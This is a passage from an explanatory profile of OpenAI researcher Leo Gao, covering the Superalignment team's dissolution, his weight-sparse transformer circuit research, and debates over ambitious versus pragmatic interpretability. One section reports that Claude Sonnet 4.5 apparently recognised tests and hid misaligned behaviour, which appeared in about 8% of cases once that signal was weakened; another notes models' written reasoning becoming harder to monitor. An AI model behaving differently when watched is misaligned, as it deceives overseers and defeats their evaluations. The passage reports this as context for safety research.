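Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and now had about 16. This was one former employee's estimate, and it covered more than the Superalignment team. He did not think the departures were coordinated: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." He could not speak for everyone's reasons, but suspected that many shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing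 risk".

There were reasonable arguments for spreading the remaining researchers across the company. Several AI safety experts told Aaron Holmes of The Information that separating Superalignment from the rest of research may have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can set the two groups against each other. Google and Meta had also broken up such teams and given similar reasons. Critics argued, Axios reported, that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources for safety work and give its researchers a say in decisions.

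OpenAI's experience doesn't fully support either argument. The team was separate, had a public promise of compute and had a cofounder at its head, but it still ran short of compute. After OpenAI dissolved the team, though, no other group had an obvious claim to the promised 20%. At the end of May OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board, but its members were Altman and three other directors, who made up half the board.

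The dissolution seems to have disrupted the interpretability researchers less. Kokotajlo said that some former team members had moved to other groups where they could do similar work. The sparse autoencoder paper came out in June, weeks after the dissolution, and listed both departed leaders as authors. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI. Any such effect did not stop this paper, whose technical subject was much less awkward for the company.

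It is not clear which group Gao joined in the summer of 2024. By late 2025 Gao was writing on LessWrong about "the openai interpretability team" and carefully separating personal opinions from the team's.

Gao is not known to have commented publicly between May and July 2024 on the resignations, the dissolution or the exit agreements. Gao has not publicly explained the decision to stay either. This silence is not evidence of the reason, because employees who agreed with Leike could have put their jobs at risk by saying so, and those who disagreed had little need to speak.

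## Gao's interpretability work and public statements since the team ended

By November 2025, a year and a half after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, Gao was on the company's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to reconstruct the computations behind a model's output. Dan Mossing led the team, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted by the blogger mishka_discord (2025).

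Gao's main publication since the dissolution came out that month. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which nearly all the weights (the strengths of the connections inside the network) are exactly zero. They hoped people could trace how a model with so few connections works.

### From sparse features to sparse connections

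Sparse autoencoders don't explain how the features in one layer of a model give rise to those in the next. Gao told the ML Perf reading group that this limitation motivated *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, according to an attendee's notes. Anthropic had tried to address it with transcoders, which use a small set of active features to predict one layer's activations from those of the layer before. But the errors compound from layer to layer, and the connections between features stay dense. Gao thought these connections should be sparse, as the relationships between things in the real world are.

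On LessWrong, leogao distinguished three kinds of sparsity. Activation sparsity, which sparse autoencoders enforce, means that each feature activates only occasionally. Circuit sparsity means that most features are not connected to most other features. Weight sparsity means that most of the model's weights are zero, which produces circuit sparsity if researchers treat the model's own neurons and channels as the features.

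Gao wanted circuit sparsity and chose weight sparsity as the most straightforward way to guarantee it. The method requires training a new model from scratch, but Gao thought clean circuits were worth that drawback.

### Finding the circuit for one task

Gao and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually lowered the share they kept, until the sparsest models had only about one nonzero weight in 1,000. They could also widen a model without adding nonzero weights, which gave it more neurons with fewer connections each.

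They then gave the models 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A circuit here consists of nodes, such as single neurons, and the nonzero weights that connect them. The search has three parts:

1. Every node $i$ gets an adjustable number $\tau_i$. If the number is positive, the node works normally. If it is negative, the node stays frozen at its average activation over the training data, so it carries no information about the current input.
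2. An optimizer adjusts these numbers to reduce both the error on the task and the number of working nodes. The switch between on and off is abrupt and gives the optimizer no slope to follow, so it uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.
3. The researchers take the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, roughly equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 86%.

The researchers also used mean ablation, which freezes nodes at their average, to test whether a circuit was sufficient for a task. They froze everything outside the circuit, and the sparse models kept their performance. To test whether the circuit was necessary, they froze only the nodes inside it, and the models lost much of their performance.

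### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must close with a double quote, and one that opens with a single quote must close with a single quote. One sparse model does this almost perfectly with 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quote of either type. A second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
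2. In a later layer, an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
4. A positive signal leads the model to predict a double quote, and a negative one a single quote.

Gao and colleagues drew this circuit in full, but its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them. A complete account of the model would also have to explain the other 32.

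Averaged across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Training forces the sparse model to have few connections, so smaller circuits don't by themselves prove that anyone understands the model better. Gao and colleagues say circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability.

A second circuit provides better evidence because it let the researchers predict a mistake. The model must close a list with either one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign that the list is nested inside another. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability.

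The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. Even so, the bracket circuit's main channels had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the explanation had another 1,217. Gao and colleagues thought it would be hard to trace this circuit without already knowing which task to look for.

In December 2025 Gao wrote that randomly chosen neurons and connections were generally much less interpretable than those in the selected circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is more hopeful. It examines single weights in several models, including one of the sparse coding models, and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights make sense on their own, which is not true of dense models. Even with an explanation for each weight, researchers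 would still have to work out what thousands of them do together.

### The cost, and bridges to ordinary models

A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build a leading model this way. They also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

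They tried to get around this with bridges, which translate between the activations of an existing dense model and those of a sparse model trained to match it. They placed a bridge before each main step of the computation. The training objective rewards accurate translations and mixtures of dense and sparse layers that give nearly the same output as the dense model alone.

To test the bridges, the researchers gave a four-layer dense model some code with a double-quoted string. They changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model to its single-quote value and translated that change back into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to predict a single quote. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. The results are preliminary, but they suggest a sparse model could help explain part of an existing one.

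Another reason for hope is that sparse and dense models do poorly on much the same text. According to the notes on Gao's talk, the correlation between their errors on individual tokens is 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models trained from different random starting points. This is only indirect evidence that they work alike internally, because two models can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

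According to the LessWrong announcement of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the main hope is for a fully interpretable model of moderate size. The announcement suggests that understanding even a model as capable as GPT-3 could greatly help in developing a general theory of cognition.

### Gao's replies to two criticisms

One LessWrong commenter argued that any useful amount of sparsity would cripple a model, citing the extra compute required. Gao replied that the estimate of 100 to 1,000 times more compute was "quite pessimistic", because the team had focused on getting the method to work and had done little to make it efficient. Gao doubted that it would ever match the usual training methods, but thought a model 100 times behind the frontier, or about one GPT generation, would still be very valuable. As an example, Gao said that if aliens gave researchers an interpretable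 GPT-3 without explaining how to build another, they could learn a great deal from it.

An interpretable model on the scale of GPT-3 would be valuable but hard to build. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and Gao's team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. More efficient training would not necessarily solve that problem.

The other criticism was that nobody can design an interpretable network by guessing which concepts it should use. The critic argued that the real world has its own natural divisions, and that a wrong guess produces a mess that gives researchers little idea of what to change. Gao took this as an indirect attack on the sparsity paper, though the critic said it wasn't.

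Gao argued that crude assumptions had already helped. Sparse autoencoders assume only that features activate rarely, yet their features seem closer to the true concepts than single neurons are. Adding the assumption that features interact sparsely made some circuits much simpler still. Gao proposed adding more such assumptions and checking whether each one makes the model easier to understand.

The evidence supports the modest version of this claim, that researchers can make progress without getting every assumption right, but it doesn't show how far the process will go. The critic would again have reason to worry if the next constraint made circuits smaller but no better at predicting what a model does.

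### The case for understanding networks fully

Gao made the general case for ambitious mechanistic interpretability in a December 2025 essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao defines its aim as "to fully understand how neural networks work". In the comments, Gao described the essay as a personal opinion that did not necessarily represent the beliefs of OpenAI's interpretability team.

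In the essay, Gao gives two main reasons for wanting this. One is that understanding a model makes it easier to find out what it is doing when its behaviour fits several explanations, for instance when it might be scheming. Gao compares this to debugging software. A programmer can add print statements and learn a little from each run, or use a debugger to inspect the program's whole state and discover several wrong assumptions at once.

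The other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. If developers know why an alignment method works, they have a better chance of predicting whether it will work on the next system, or at least of noticing before it fails. Gao compares working without that understanding to changing software settings until a bug disappears, without knowing what might break the software again.

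Gao thought researchers could measure progress in ambitious interpretability work, which critics often say has no clear measure of success. He conceded that "full understanding" has no watertight definition. To test an explanation of a feature, researchers can replace the model's activations with ones predicted from the written explanation and see how much performance drops. For circuits, they can use causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should make no difference if the explanation is correct. This is a stricter test than mean ablation.

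Every existing method scored exactly zero on the strongest of these tests that Gao knew of, so researchers had to use weaker ones. A circuit that passes a harder test may look no more impressive than an older circuit, which can weaken the incentive to use harder tests, and Gao wanted the field to give researchers more credit for rigour.

As evidence of progress, Gao compared the new method's results with a well-known circuit from 2022. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out a large part of the network. With the new method, Gao's team could explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledged that the comparison was not quite fair, because the earlier researchers were explaining an existing model, while Gao's team had trained one to be easy to explain.

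Gao's next goal was an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. Studying it might reveal recurring patterns that would help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2. Gao wrote that full understanding "might not even be possible", but that the potential benefit justified the attempt.

### Is full understanding attainable?

One commenter on the essay thought no person could hold a full understanding of an AI system in mind, because the world is very detailed and AI systems absorb much of that detail. A weaker goal would be for a person to be able to answer any particular question about the system, given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, that person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the network.

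The commenter also doubted that approximate arguments would be much more reliable than simpler methods. When researchers disable one part of a network, another may compensate, which makes the first part look less important than it was. The commenter asked why ambitious researchers' work should not be called pragmatic if they settle for approximate answers.

This is a strong objection to the word "fully". The quotation-mark circuit is a small example, since most of the connections to its components are not part of the circuit. The objection is weaker against the research itself, because the commenter liked most of the ambitious projects and agreed with Gao's second reason for pursuing them, that many were more likely to apply to very different future systems.

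Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from the ambitious goal by then. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that progress toward it, including their own, had disappointed them. They now start with a concrete safety problem, try the simplest method first and judge the work by whether it helps. They saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough for frontier use. They wanted ambitious research to continue, but thought most additional researchers would do more good elsewhere.

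Their main example came from Anthropic. Its tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model could tell it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team weakened the internal signal associated with recognising a test, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The team found the signal by comparing one pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

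This counts against Gao's first reason, because researchers with very limited understanding found something that the model's behaviour did not reveal. It bears less on his second reason, because a method that worked on Sonnet 4.5 may fail on a later model, and without knowing why it worked, nobody can predict when. Nanda and colleagues would retest the method on each new model, which is sensible as long as a failure is noticeable and does no serious harm.

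Both Nanda and Lindsey had commented on drafts of Gao's essay. A year later Anthropic's team changed its priorities too. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had focused on fully understanding networks but now preferred work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text were already helping to monitor models in use.

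Lindsey's reasons are partly about urgency. Models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Anthropic needs to investigate serious misbehaviour now. Gao's programme has little to offer on that timescale, and if AGI is only a few years away, even a successful GPT-1 project might come too late to help. Gao's approach looks better if progress is slower, or if AI systems can take over much of the interpretability work.

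### A possible AI bubble

In August 2024 Gao also remarked that a recession would affect alignment work at AI labs. In late 2025 Gao argued on LessWrong that people there were not taking the possibility of an AI bubble seriously enough. If data centres turned out to be worth much less than expected, investors and banks could lose a lot of money, and the losses might cause a wider recession. AI could still be important after a bubble burst, as the internet was after the dot-com crash.

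Gao thought this should influence decisions such as how much lab employees save, how much company stock they keep and how strongly researchers tell policymakers that AGI is near. Gao expected that after a crash, public opinion would swing from treating AGI as inevitable to treating it as impossible. Longer timelines would also leave more time for speculative research that takes years to produce results, which is the kind Gao does.

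### Interpretability at OpenAI and Gao's position in late 2026

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes interpretability as a complement to its other safety work, such as scalable oversight, adversarial training and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The post distinguishes two forms of interpretability. One is reading the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which is useful now but may become less reliable. The other is working out the model's internal mechanisms, which has been less useful so far but could explain much more.

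The first form has since become harder. Lindsey cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This strengthens the case for looking inside models, but when OpenAI published Gao's method, the sparse models were much smaller than frontier models and large parts of their computation remained unexplained. Gao and colleagues suggested using the method more narrowly, by training a sparse model to match a dense one only on an important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

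It is not publicly clear what Gao is working on in late 2026. The November 2025 paper lists Gao at OpenAI, and Gao was still writing about the company's interpretability team the following month. A June 2026 copy of Gao's X biography reads "working on AGI alignment", lists circuit sparsity as past work and names no employer. People often leave their employer out of a short biography, so the omission doesn't suggest that Gao has left OpenAI. Gao may have moved on from circuit sparsity, or may have listed it as past work only because the paper was finished.
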